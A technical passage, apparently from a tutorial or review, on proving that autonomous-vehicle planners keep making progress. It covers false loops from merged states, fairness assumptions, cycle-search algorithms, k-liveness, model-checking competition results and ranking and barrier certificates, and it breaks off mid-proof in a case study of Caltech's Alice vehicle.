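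Sampling can omit transitions. Peper and colleagues use a simple steered vehicle whose position and heading fall into 1,000 equal cells. After 10,000 random samples, they have 95% confidence that the missing transitions account for less than 10% of random one-step moves. They add that the model then contains every transition whose probability is at least 10%. But each cell receives only about 0.1% of the samples, so no transition is that likely and the guarantee covers none of them. By the same formula, lowering the threshold to 0.1% would take more than 85 million samples. A missing transition may be the one that leads to a crash or closes a loop, so the soundness rule does not apply to a sampled model.

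### Loops that come from merging states

The rule holds for liveness as well as safety, but over-approximation is much less useful for liveness. Suppose a car moves at a steady 2 m/s, and the model has ten-metre cells and one-second steps. After one step, a car that was in the first eight metres of a cell is still in that cell, and a car that was in the last two metres is in the next one. The model doesn't distinguish these positions, so cell 0 has two successors, itself and cell 1, and one run of the model stays in cell 0 for ever. "The car eventually reaches cell 1" is therefore false in the model, even though the real car always leaves cell 0 within five seconds.

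A safety proof remains valid after the same merging. "The car never rolls back into cell −1" still holds, because no transition leads there. A step from a cell to itself makes no new cell reachable, so it cannot break an invariant, but a run can violate a liveness property by repeating that step for ever.

The loop is false because the modeller merged the positions, but it can be real if the planner itself acts on merged states. Chandler describes a robot that registers only whether an obstacle is to its left or right and turns away from it. Such a robot can double back and get trapped in a corner. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, gave a robot its own small model checker so that it could plan several steps ahead. SPIN was too slow for this because compiling the overtaking model took three seconds, although checking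 it took only about 20 milliseconds. Their method assumes that nothing around the robot moves.

### Removing the false loops

Smaller cells remove the self-loop only if the car moves fast enough. With two-metre cells, the rolling car changes cell at every step, so the self-loop disappears, but at 1 m/s it remains. If the car may creep at any speed above zero, no fixed cell size removes it. Smaller cells also make the model larger. Going from ten-metre to two-metre cells raises the number of cells in a kilometre of road from 100 to 500, and the number of possible positions for two cars from 10,000 to 250,000.

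False loops can also run through several cells. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) removes them by following the real motion until it leaves the cells in the loop, then adding the points along the way as new states. The proof assumes that the real system has no periodic runs. That is reasonable for a system that settles at a single point, but whether a planner has such runs is much of what we want to find out.

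A proof that the car leaves the cell allows the modeller to keep large cells. One way to prove this is to take all the positions in the cell, move them forward one step, keep those still in the cell, and repeat until none remain. For the rolling car, this gives [0, 10), [2, 10), [4, 10), [6, 10), [8, 10) and then the empty set, so the car leaves within five steps. *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) uses a quicker test. It computes the smallest and largest change in each coordinate among the moves that stay in the cell. If the smallest is above zero or the largest is below zero, the system keeps moving in one direction and must leave. The rolling car passes because both values are 2. A car that may stop fails because its smallest change is 0, so the model correctly keeps the loop on that cell.

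Peper and colleagues also offer a sampled version. In their example, 100 simulated vehicles all leave a cell within ten steps, from which they conclude with 90% confidence that at least 79% of starting points do so. The printed calculation uses 10 instead of 100 for the number of samples. With 100, their formula gives 97.7%. Neither figure rules out a starting point from which the vehicle never leaves, but the cell's geometry does at the speed they specify. The cell is four units long and includes only headings within 18 degrees of its long-range direction of travel, so a vehicle in it advances at least 2.37 units per step and leaves within two steps.

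As a side effect, deleting a self-loop makes the rolling car cross ten metres in one step of the model instead of five steps, so the model can no longer support a proof about a deadline. Any other cars in the model also get one step instead of five, so a collision may go unnoticed.

**A fairness assumption** avoids this by keeping the self-loop but excluding runs that follow it for ever. It needs the same proof that the car leaves, or it may hide a real loop. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (Schmuck, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot with two targets and a controller for driving to each. Its model merges all the positions away from the targets into one state, so even a robot that steadily uses one controller appears able to drive for ever without arriving. The paper adds the assumption that the robot reaches a target if it keeps using that target's controller.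 This removes the false loop, but the assumption doesn't cover a robot that keeps switching between controllers, so the model still shows a loop for a planner that never settles on one target.

There is also a general result for finite models, which *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) attributes to Kesten, Pnueli and Vardi. If a liveness property holds for the real system, there is always a finite abstraction that proves it, provided that the modeller first adds a monitor for a ranking function, the decreasing quantity used in liveness proofs. For the rolling car, the ranking function could be the distance to the end of the cell, because each pass through the self-loop reduces it.

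### How much freedom the traffic should have

Letting the modelled traffic behave in more ways only strengthens a safety proof. But progress can't be proved if traffic can behave in any way at all, because it might never leave a gap, so the requirement needed an assumption about gaps. Schmuck and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a game in which one player asks for permission and the other can always answer "wait".

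The opposite mistake is to make the other drivers too polite. Suppose they always stop for a car that noses out, so E(W, 1) = {1}. This removes the state (N, 0) from the model, along with the loop between (W, 1) and (N, 0). A checker will then prove G F g → G F D, meaning that recurring gaps of any length are enough. On a street where drivers do not stop, the same planner can still keep nosing out and withdrawing forever.

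The overtaking study used favourable traffic in its tests as well as its model. The simulator placed each new oncoming car 8 to 20 cells (168 to 420 metres) behind the one before. It also never put more than three vehicles in a row in the automated car's lane, because a longer row would have made overtaking impossible. SPIN always found a manoeuvre in the recorded runs, but that is weak evidence that the planner would keep making progress on a crowded road.

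It is better to base the limits on what other road users can physically do. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that even a safety result depends on the capabilities of the obstacles as well as the robot. An engineer can measure a maximum speed for oncoming cars, but that limit does not guarantee that gaps in the traffic will keep appearing.

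### Events between steps and errors in sensing

A model with time steps omits whatever happens between them. Pagojus and colleagues describe a crash check that compares the cars' positions after each action. If the automated car accelerates towards an oncoming car two cells ahead, the oncoming car is one cell behind it after the step, and the two have never shared a cell. Checking the danger zone detects this, because the zone covers three successive cells and a three-cell jump cannot skip all of them. The emergency model has no danger zone, so the crash check can miss a head-on collision there.

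Smaller steps reduce the error but don't remove it. In Peper and colleagues' tutorial, the steered vehicle moves 2.5 units per step and must stay more than 5 units from an obstacle's centre. Its straight path between two permitted points can still cut about 0.16 units into the forbidden circle. Requiring a distance of 5.16 units at the sampled moments would prevent this.

Time steps can also distort progress. In the van example with oncoming cars every six seconds, a model with six-second steps would show the same traffic at every step. The lane would always appear clear if the steps fell just after a car passed, but if they fell at most other points in the cycle, it would always appear blocked, even to an improved planner that checked every second.

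Models also commonly assume perfect sensing, as the model of the Bosch and Cariad planner did. Pagojus and colleagues ran their simulation until it had failed twelve times, over 525 kilometres and 2,672 overtaken vehicles. Eleven of the failures came from sensing and one from steering. In six cases the sensor data showed an empty cell between two vehicles where there was none, so the plans were sound for the modelled traffic but not for the actual traffic.

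We can model such errors by giving the planner a reading r instead of g itself. The errors need a limit, because if r may always be wrong, the planner may never register a gap. Suppose that r misses at most one step of each gap and is otherwise correct. A gap of two steps is then no longer enough for the car to pass the van. A gap of three can also fail, because the readings 1, 0, 1 make the car nose out, withdraw and nose out again just as the gap ends. A gap of four steps always works. Worse sensors therefore require a stronger fairness assumption about traffic.

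### Several planners on one road

So far only one vehicle has had a planner. When several do, each planner may satisfy its own requirement A → G F D while none of the vehicles moves. For example, four cars around a small block may each be waiting for the space that the next one occupies. Each planner meets its requirement because its assumption A about gaps is false, but the gaps are missing because of the other planners.

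*Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* (Au, 2011) models a road network as a set of positions that hold one vehicle each. In a hard gridlock, a group of vehicles occupies every position that any of them could move to next. Au proves that hard gridlock cannot happen if the network, apart from its entrances and exits, lets a vehicle get from any position to any other. Some path then leads from the group to an exit. A vehicle in the group could move next to the first position on that path outside the group, so the group must already occupy that position, which is a contradiction.

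The four cars can still block one another if each keeps to its own route, even when a side street is free. For vehicles with fixed routes, Au proves that every one arrives under three further conditions. Traffic control must eventually let a vehicle move if its next position keeps becoming free, vehicles competing for a position must get fair turns, and vehicles must never form a circle in which each waits for the next. Without such a circle, the chain from each waiting vehicle to the one blocking it ends at a vehicle with a free position ahead. That vehicle eventually moves, then the one behind it, and so on back along the chain.

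The condition about circles is an invariant, so a verifier can check it by searching for states that violate it. Fair turns need a mechanism, such as one of Au's junction policies, in which a vehicle's priority grows with its waiting time until it must receive a slot, provided that it and the vehicles ahead of it keep renewing their requests. In the arrival proof, each vehicle also leaves the network as soon as it reaches its destination, so the proof does not cover a queue outside a full car park.

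## Searching a finite model for a loop

A finite model has finitely many states, so a run that never ends must keep returning to some of them. A computer can therefore decide whether G F D holds for every pattern of traffic that the model allows. If any run breaks the requirement, then so does some lasso, a run that follows a finite path into a cycle and repeats that cycle for ever. A model checker searches for such a lasso as a counterexample, and proves the requirement by showing that none exists. Xia, Cimatti and colleagues point out in *Avoiding the Shoals* that this proof works only for finite models. With infinitely many states, a requirement can fail without any lasso, as in the rising counter example.

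### From the requirement to a cycle

The requirement is A → G F D, where A is the assumption about traffic. A run violates it if A holds and, from some point on, D never occurs, written A ∧ F G ¬D. The model checker searches for such a run in three steps.

1. Find every state that is reachable from the start.
2. Delete the D states and the transitions into and out of them.
3. Look for a cycle in what is left that satisfies A when it repeats for ever.

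The order of the first two steps matters. A planner may pass three vans and then get stuck behind the fourth, so the path to the cycle runs through D. A search that deleted D first would stop at the first van and miss the cycle.

Deleting the states where D holds is a shortcut that suits G F D. For an arbitrary formula, as Giacobbe and colleagues explain, the checker builds a Büchi automaton that recognises violations and runs it in step with the model. Such an automaton reads a run state by state and accepts the run if it can visit marked automaton states infinitely often while doing so. The automaton for F G ¬D has two states, of which the second is marked. It may jump from the first to the second at any moment, which represents the assumption that D has occurred for the last time, and afterwards it can continue only while D is false. Combining the model with the second state therefore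 gives the model with the states where D holds deleted. The number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

### The parked van, checked by hand

The car behind the van has four modes, and g is 1 when the oncoming lane has a gap. The next mode after P or D does not depend on g, so we can merge the two P states and the two D states. That leaves six states, and a digit in a state's name gives the value of g.

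| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| W0 | W0, W1 |
| W1 | N0, N1 |
| N0 | W0, W1 |
| N1 | P |
| P | D |
| D | W0, W1 |

Once we delete D, P leads nowhere and N1 leads only to P, so neither lies on a cycle. The other three states, W0, W1 and N0, can all reach one another, and every cycle without D lies among them. Whether any of these cycles is a counterexample depends on A.

With no assumption, the car may wait in W0 forever. Assuming G F g rules out that loop because it never contains a gap, but still allows the lasso W1, N0, W1, N0, ..., in which the gap opens whenever the car waits and closes whenever it noses out.

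Under G F (g ∧ X g), a violating cycle must contain two successive states with g = 1. Of the three remaining states, only W1 has g = 1, and its only successor among them is N0. No violating cycle is left, so the property holds.

### Strongly connected components

A strongly connected component is a maximal set of states that can all reach one another. {W0, W1, N0} is one. N1 and P each form a component alone, but neither state has a transition to itself, so these components contain no cycle.

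Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components in one depth-first search, which follows transitions as far as it can and backs up when it finds nothing new. The algorithm numbers the states in the order it meets them and keeps them on a stack. For each state, it records the lowest-numbered state still on the stack that the search has found a way back to. If a state's recorded state is itself when the search backs out of it, that state and everything above it on the stack form a component, and the algorithm removes them from the stack. The running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions.

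Components make fairness easy to check, because a component that contains any cycle also contains a cycle that visits all its states. To test an assumption that several events each recur, the checker only has to determine whether one component contains them all. *TEMPORA* (2025) does this for timed automata, which are finite-state models with clocks. Its algorithm stores the labels found so far in each component and looks for a component with every required label. TLC, the model checker for the specification language TLA+, also searches for components, according to TLA+'s *Liveness Checking Algorithm in TLC*.

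Checking under strong fairness takes extra rounds of search. One such assumption is that if a car noses out infinitely often, it finds a gap infinitely often while nosing out, G F N → G F (N ∧ g). The component {W0, W1, N0} contains N0 but not N1, so a run that stays in it and visits N0 infinitely often breaks the assumption. The checker deletes N0 and searches again. It finds the loop on W0, which satisfies the assumption because the car eventually stops nosing out. The assumption is therefore not enough by itself to prove progress.

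Adding the assumption G F g rules out the loop on W0, which contains no gap, but it completes the proof only by assuming away the lasso between W1 and N0. Each strong fairness assumption adds at most one round to the search, so it still takes little computation relative to the size of the model.

### Nested depth-first search

SPIN traditionally looks for cycles with two nested depth-first searches. The outer search explores the model, and each time it backs out of a marked state, it starts an inner search for a path from that state back to itself. For the assumption G F g, the marked states are those outside D with g = 1.

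In the van example, the outer search might go from W0 to W1 and then to N0, where it finds nothing new. It backs up to W1 and goes on to N1 and P. P is a dead end, so the search backs out of P and then of N1. Because N1 is marked, an inner search starts there, but it reaches P and fails. The outer search then backs out of W1, and the inner search from there goes to N0 and back to W1, which closes the lasso.

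An inner search never revisits a state that an earlier inner search has visited. This limits the total work to about two visits per state, but skipping those states is safe only because each inner search starts as the outer search backtracks from a marked state. If the inner searches started when the outer search first reached a marked state, one could visit a state that a later one needed for its cycle, and the later search would then miss the cycle.

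The method needs only two extra bits per stored state, but it handles only one set of marked states at a time, so an assumption with several recurring events requires several linked copies of the model. Both this search and the component search can generate states as they go and stop at the first violating cycle, often long before building the whole model.

### How long a wait exposes a loop

Suppose there is no fairness assumption and n of the reachable states lie outside D. If a run contains n + 1 successive states outside D, two of them must be the same state, by the pigeonhole principle. The possible next steps in the model depend only on the present state, so the steps between the two occurrences can repeat forever. None of the repeated states is in D, so the result is a lasso that violates G F D.

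Conversely, if no run contains such a stretch, then D is never more than n steps away. On a finite model without fairness, G F D is therefore equivalent to the deadline G F≤n D, which a safety checker can verify. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) used this fact for the simpler requirement that something eventually happens. Writing out every step up to the deadline would give a very large formula, so they added a counter to the model instead. In the six-state van model n is 5, and any six successive states without D contain a loop.

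The n-step bound does not hold under a fairness assumption. If we assume G F (g ∧ X g), the requirement holds, but the car may spend a thousand steps in W0 before the first two-step gap arrives. The repeats of W0 reveal a loop, but any run that stays in the loop forever violates the assumption, so the loop is not a counterexample. An engineer who tests the planner in a simulator under this assumption therefore cannot report a failure just because the car has waited more than n steps.

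The number of gaps is still bounded. A step is clear if the lane is clear both before and after it. If a stretch without D contains more than n clear steps, two of them start from the same state. The part of the run between those two starts includes the first of these two steps, so repeating it forever satisfies the assumption, and the resulting lasso is a genuine counterexample.

### Encoding a lasso as a formula

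Bounded model checking searches for a lasso without listing states. It describes a run of k steps by a logical formula and gives this to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. Let I(s) mean that s is a starting state and T(s, s′) that the model can move from s to s′. The first part of the formula describes a run of the model:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ).

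The second part requires the run to end in a violating cycle. For at least one position l before k, all of the following must hold:

- sₗ = sₖ, so the run returns to an earlier state;
- D is false at every position from l to k − 1;
- g is true at one or more of those positions, which makes the cycle satisfy G F g.

Each state of the van model fits in three bits, two for the mode and one for g, so a run of k steps needs 3(k + 1) variables. For k = 1 the formula has no solution, because the only state that can follow itself is W0, where g is false. For k = 2 the solver can return W1, N0, W1. To check G F (g ∧ X g), we replace the last condition with the requirement that g be true at two successive positions of the cycle. The formula then has no solution for any k.

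If a search up to k steps finds nothing, no violating lasso has k steps or fewer, counting the path and the cycle together, but a longer one may exist. Suppose a programming error leaves the planner in W forever after the fiftieth van. The car needs at least 200 steps to get that far, so even with two-step gaps recurring, the shortest violating lasso has 201 steps, and a search up to k = 200 misses it.

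For a single assumption like G F g or G F (g ∧ X g), a search up to the total number of states is a proof if it finds no violation. If there is a violating cycle, there is one that visits no state twice, and we can reach it by a path that does not touch it earlier. The path and the cycle together contain each state at most once. In the van example, trying every k up to 8, the number of states before merging, is therefore enough. A realistic model has far too many states for this, so an engineer usually has to stop much earlier.

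### Saving a state and checking for its return

Another method lets a safety checker find the loop. At a moment of its choosing, the checker saves a copy of the current state, and from then on it looks for a return to that state. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) uses this conversion to check C programs with hardware model checkers, many of which cannot handle liveness directly. It adds a free input called save, a bit called saved and a second copy of every state variable. The bit changes by the rule

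saved′ = save ∨ saved,

so once it is 1 it stays 1. The bad state is one in which a saved state has come back.

For the van we need two more bits, which record whether D and a gap have occurred since the copy was made. Suppose the checker saves W1 at the start, and the car moves to N0 and then back to W1. The current state matches the copy, D has not occurred and there has been a gap, so this is a bad state. The two-step path to it is an ordinary safety counterexample that describes a lasso. If the checker proves that no bad state is reachable, G F g → G F D holds. Xia and colleagues describe the translation as sound and complete, meaning that it finds every loop and reports only real ones.

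Saving a copy of the state makes the model larger. Before the save, the van model is in one of eight states. After it, if we abandon every run in which D occurs, the saved copy and the current state can each be any of the six states outside D, and the gap bit has two values, which gives 72 combinations. The total is at most 80 states instead of eight. By the same count, a million states outside D can become about two trillion.

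Irrelevant variables make this worse. Suppose the model includes a step counter that runs from 0 to 999, starts again, and affects nothing else. The two-step loop between W1 and N0 would then take 1,000 steps to return to its saved state. Leaving the counter out of the comparison avoids this. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* could make such a reduction in only one of its two program encodings. In the other, every variable matters, and the lasso may become substantially longer.

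### Counting gaps instead of steps

The bound on the number of gaps leads to k-liveness, which *A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts* (Claessen and Sörensson) introduced for hardware. The algorithm starts with k = 0 and uses a safety checker to try to prove that the fairness event occurs at most k times in any stretch without progress. If the proof fails, the algorithm raises k by one and tries again. If the proof succeeds for any k, the liveness property holds, because a violating run would contain the event infinitely often.

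In the van example, the event is a clear step, meaning that the lane is clear both before and after the step. The bound k = 0 fails because the car can move from W1 to N1. The bound k = 1 fails because the lane may still be clear when the car reaches P. The bound k = 2 succeeds because the next state is D. If we counted all steps instead, no bound would succeed, because the car can wait in W0 for any length of time. Claessen and Sörensson give a small example of the same difficulty, in which a property holds on every run although no fixed number of steps suffices.

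They tested the method on 52 circuit problems from a competition, all of which at least one of the compared algorithms could solve. The k they needed was often very small, and they also found a way to reduce it. Some variables can change only once, such as a flag that records a call to a remote operator and is never reset. Such a flag must stay constant on any cycle, so the checker may assume that it has already settled. The search for these variables is fast because it looks at only two successive states at a time, but it misses some of them.

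If the property is false, k-liveness may never finish. Under G F g, the car can alternate between W1 and N0 and meet any number of gaps without passing the van, so every k fails. Claessen and Sörensson therefore recommended running a separate search for counterexamples alongside k-liveness. Aleksandrowicz, Baumgartner and colleagues later extended k-liveness to detect failures itself in *Generalized Counterexamples to Liveness Properties*. Their counterexamples specify only the values needed to show that a loop exists, and can be exponentially shorter than complete ones.

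An older algorithm, FAIR, picks a reachable state that a violating cycle might contain and uses a safety checker to test whether the system can return to it. If it can't, FAIR rules out that state and others like it, then picks another. Ivrii, Nevo and Baumgartner combined FAIR with k-LIVENESS in *k-FAIR = k-LIVENESS + FAIR* because the two algorithms do well on different problems.

Xia and colleagues' algorithm, rlive, builds the cycle one event at a time. In the van example under G F g, it looks for states outside D with g = 1. Suppose it reaches W1 first and then N1. From N1 the car can only go to P, and from there it can't reach another such state without passing through D. The safety checker's proof of this gives rlive a set of states to avoid, called a shoal, which here is {P}. N1 leads only into the shoal, so rlive discards it, backs up to W1 and finds the route through N0 back to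 W1. Reaching W1 again gives a lasso. If every route ended in a shoal, the property would hold. In Xia and colleagues' experiments on competition circuits, rlive solved more problems than FAIR, k-liveness or their combination. In *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues extend the algorithm to models with infinitely many states.

### State explosion

The search takes time proportional to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of components in the model. A car with 100 possible positions and ten possible speeds has 1,000 states. Two such cars have a million combined states, and five have 10¹⁵. A program that examined a million states per second would need more than 30 years to visit them all, and would run out of memory much sooner. Each additional bit in the planner's memory can double the total.

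This is called state explosion. Symbolic methods reduce it by using formulas or compact graphs to represent large sets of states at once. The older ones use compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, these methods give complete answers, but the diagrams often grow too large when a design involves arithmetic. Planners compute distances and speeds, so they are likely to have the same problem. SAT-based bounded search handles arithmetic better but stops at a fixed depth. IC3, another SAT-based method, can check safety properties without a depth limit, and both k-liveness and rlive use it for their individual safety checks.

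Looking for a loop can be much harder than looking for a bad state, even in the same model. For timed automata, both problems have the same worst-case complexity (PSPACE-complete). But in *Why liveness for timed automata is hard, and what we can do about it*, Herbreteau, Srivathsan and colleagues constructed a family of automata for which the standard reachability algorithm takes polynomial time while the liveness problem is still PSPACE-hard. A tool that quickly checks a planner for collisions may therefore fail to finish when checking the same planner for progress.

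Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out distant cars or merging positions, but merging can create false loops. If a search runs out of time or memory, any lasso it has already found is still a valid counterexample in the model. If it has found none, the result is unknown.

### Results from recent competitions

Competitions give some idea of what current tools can handle, although none of those below uses driving planners. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports the closest match, a liveness track for digital circuits that the organisers reintroduced after several years without one. Each tool had an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory per problem. nuXmv solved 220 of the 264 problems, finding a violation in 107 and a proof in 113. Super-prove, an older winner that the organisers ran outside the competition, solved 182, including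 four that nuXmv did not. Neither tool solved the remaining 40.

nuXmv was the only competing entrant, and all the problems came from the 2017 competition, so its developers had had years to study them. The result is better evidence that large circuits are within reach than that liveness checking has improved. Entrants had to supply a checkable lasso for every violation. Proofs of liveness carried no such requirement, although the main safety track demanded certificates for proofs as well. Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Certifying rlive*, are working on that gap, and observe that proofs are much harder to generate for liveness than for invariants.

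The 2026 Model Checking Contest used Petri nets, which describe concurrent systems by tokens that move between places. Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2026), in *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, report that the tool Tapaal gave 58,135 of the 62,496 requested answers on LTL formulas correctly, or about 93%. Each run had 16 GB of memory and at most an hour. LTL also includes safety formulas, so the figure does not measure loop detection alone.

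For ordinary C code, the nearest equivalent is termination, meaning that a program always ends. A planner is supposed to run indefinitely, but an engineer can put it in a test program that ends at the next D and check whether that program always terminates. At SV-COMP (2026), the annual software verification competition, the termination category had 2,146 tasks, 800 of which contained a non-terminating run. PROTON won with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, followed by UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077.

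These scores are points, not percentages of tasks solved. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, explain that a correct proof earns two points and a correctly reported violation earns one, while a wrong proof loses 32 and a false alarm loses 16. The organisers then adjust for differences in subcategory size. Tools had 15 minutes of processor time per task, much less than a team checking one planner could allow.

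Giacobbe and colleagues train a small neural network as a ranking function instead of searching for a cycle. Its value must never rise and must fall at every marked state of the combined model and automaton. A solver then checks the network over all states, so the proof does not depend on the quality of the training. For the van under G F (g ∧ X g), we can assign the values by hand: 2 for W0, W1 and N0, 1 for N1, and 0 for P. The value falls on every clear step and never rises, so at most two clear steps can occur before D, the same bound that k-liveness gives.

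The method was faster than the best competing model checker for each task on 66% of the hardware tasks that involved only liveness, and at least ten times faster on 46%. If training fails to produce suitable numbers, the method does not return a lasso, and the failure may be because the network is too small or because the property is false.

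## Proving progress when position and speed are continuous

The van model has only eight states because it reduces the car to a mode and the oncoming lane to one bit. A real car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a computer cannot list the states and search them for a cycle. As with the rising counter, a run can also fail to make progress without ever repeating a state. Suppose a car is ten metres from a waypoint and covers half the remaining distance at each step, so that it is 5 metres away, then 2.5, then 1.25. It never repeats a state because it is always getting closer, but it never reaches the waypoint.

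Merging positions into cells makes the model finite, but can create false loops. The alternative is to keep the states continuous and work with sets of states, or with functions that assign a number to every state.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

Let R₀ be the set of permitted starting states, and let Rₖ₊₁ be the set of states the system can move to in one step from a state in Rₖ. Then Rₖ is the forward reachable set after k steps.

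Suppose the car starts between 10 and 12 metres from the waypoint and covers between 0.5 and 1 metre per step. After k steps its distance is between 10 − k and 12 − 0.5k metres, where a negative distance means the car has passed the waypoint. At k = 24 the upper limit is zero, which proves that all of the infinitely many possible runs reach the waypoint within 24 steps.

Calculating 24 steps does not prove safety for all time. Suppose there is a wall 20 metres beyond the waypoint and the car does not brake. After 24 steps the car is at most 14 metres past the waypoint, so no run has hit the wall yet, but the fastest run hits it at step 30. A fixed number of steps is enough to check a deadline, but to prove that the car never collides, we have to continue until the calculation produces no new states. If Rₖ₊₁ lies inside the union of the earlier sets, so does every later set, which means that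 the union is an invariant and the calculation has reached a fixed point.

The reachable sets of a turning car have complicated shapes, so tools replace them with larger sets that have simpler shapes. The excess can grow from step to step, so the larger set may touch a wall that the car cannot reach.

A backward calculation starts from the states we want to reach or avoid and works out which states lead there. Tabbara and colleagues define two sets of these earlier states for a system whose controls have not yet been chosen. The backward reachable set contains the states from which no choice of controls can avoid failure. The reach-avoid set contains the states from which some choice of controls reaches the target without failure on the way. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, solves a differential equation on a grid and generally does not account for the error from the grid,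 so it can class an unsafe state as safe.

Tabbara and colleagues instead compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a score for each state, in systems with up to five state variables. The score is positive exactly when the car can reach the target safely, and it is multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for each step the car needs. A positive lower bound therefore limits the arrival time under suitable controls, but a planner that chooses other controls may never arrive. For example, if no state scores more than 1, γ is 0.9 and the lower bound is 0.5, the car can reach the target within six steps, because 0.9⁷ is less than 0.5.

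### Certificates for safety and for arrival

A certificate is a function that proves a property of every run, although we only have to check it one step at a time. Write x for a state and x′ for any state that can follow it. A barrier certificate B proves safety. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications*, give its conditions as

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
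- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every step, where λ is a positive constant.

The system starts where B is zero or negative, and no step can make B positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For example, let e be a car's sideways distance in metres from the centre of its lane. It starts with |e| ≤ 0.5 and must keep |e| below 1. At each step the steering removes a fifth of the offset, and the wind adds at most 0.1 metres, so |e′| ≤ 0.8|e| + 0.1. Take B = |e| − 0.5. Then B(x′) ≤ 0.8|e| − 0.4 = 0.8B(x), which meets the third condition with λ = 0.8. The car therefore stays in its lane forever, but B does not prove that it makes progress, because the same B would also work for a parked car.

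To prove arrival, we need a quantity that runs out. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) gives the usual definition of a ranking function V for computer programs:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every reachable state,
- V(x′) ≤ V(x) − 1 for every step until the program reaches its target.

V cannot keep falling by 1 without becoming negative, so every run reaches the target. Any fixed decrease η > 0 also works, since we can divide V by η. The paper extends the idea to games in which an opponent makes some of the moves, as oncoming traffic might. A ranking certificate then proves that the player trying to reach the target has a winning strategy, and gives a way to construct it.

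Suppose a car is d metres from a waypoint and covers at least 0.5 metres per step. After k steps, the remaining distance V is at most d − 0.5k, which is zero when k = 2d. The car therefore arrives within 2d steps, rounded up to a whole number. From ten metres away, it needs at most 20 steps, whatever its exact speed at each step.

The proof fails if we know only that the car covers some distance at every step. The car that halves its remaining distance makes V fall at every step, but V never reaches zero. A car can even remain far from its goal. If it covers 0.5 metres, then 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, it travels less than one metre in total, so a car that starts ten metres away never gets within nine metres. A quantity that takes only whole-number values avoids this problem, because whenever it falls, it falls by at least one.

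We can still prove something about the car that halves its distance if we only require it to get close to the target. Control engineers often use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose fall shows that a system settles at a point. One common condition is V(x′) ≤ cV(x) with c below 1, so V loses at least a fixed share of its value at each step. After k steps, V is at most cᵏ times its starting value. With c = 0.5, the car gets from ten metres to within ten centimetres in seven steps, because 2⁷ is more than 100. The car that stops at nine metres meets no such condition, since each step removes a smaller share of the remaining distance than the one before.

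Oumer and colleagues describe a Büchi ranking function for repeated arrival at D, written G F D. The function must fall by at least η at every step from a state outside D, but it may jump up again at D, just as the distance to the next van jumps up when the car passes a van. A car covers no distance while it waits for oncoming traffic, so an engineer has to assume that gaps recur and require the function to fall only on clear steps, as in the van model.

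### Arriving without a collision on the way

A reach-avoid certificate combines a barrier with a ranking function. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare several versions for random systems. Without the randomness, one of them reduces to a single function V and two positive constants, c and η:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state,
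- V(x) ≤ c for every starting state,
- V(x) > c for every unsafe state,
- V(x′) ≤ V(x) − η for every step from a state outside the target where V(x) ≤ c.

The system starts with V at or below c, and V can only fall until the system arrives. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, where V is above c. V can fall at most c/η times, so the system also arrives.

We can build such a function for a car that starts up to ten metres from the waypoint and up to half a metre from the lane's centre. Let d now be the remaining distance at each moment, and take

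V = d + 21 × max(0, |e| − 0.5).

At the start, the second term is zero, so V is at most 10, and we set c = 10. At the edge of the lane, where |e| = 1, the second term alone is 10.5, so V is above c. Steering never increases the second term, and d falls by at least 0.5 per step, so V also falls by at least 0.5 per step. The car therefore reaches the waypoint within 20 steps without leaving its lane.

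### Alice in the intersection

Caltech built a driverless vehicle called Alice for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. At the National Qualifying Event, Alice completed two of its three tasks. In the third, which involved left turns while merging into traffic, it got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, stuttering in the middle of an intersection, and nearly had a collision.

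*Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, 2009) traces the stutter to the interaction of three parts of the software. The path planner, which reacted relatively slowly, produced waypoints from the road map, obstacles and mission goals. A separate obstacle-avoidance system braked hard when Alice came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from the planned path. The low-level controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the steering mechanism.

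When Alice accelerated from a low speed into a sharp left turn, the steering limit prevented it from following the path. It drifted off, and the obstacle-avoidance system braked. Alice was then moving slowly again, with the turn still ahead and the same steering limit, so the cycle repeated. Each part worked as its designers intended, but their interaction kept Alice from completing the turn.

Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of field tests had not revealed the fault. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that it appeared only when the controller, the obstacle avoidance and the vehicle interacted in a very specific way.

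For the proof, the group modelled the controller and the vehicle mathematically after the competition. Every Δ seconds, the controller measures the deviation e₁, which is the vehicle's distance from the straight segment between two waypoints, and the disorientation e₂, which is the angle between the vehicle's heading and that segment. It then turns the wheels by −k₁e₁ − k₂e₂, but never by more than δv, where v is the speed and k₁, k₂ and δ are constants.

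The proof uses a series of sets I₀, I₁, I₂, .... A state belongs to Iₖ if

- |e₁| ≤ aₖ,
- |k₁e₁ + k₂e₂| ≤ bₖ,
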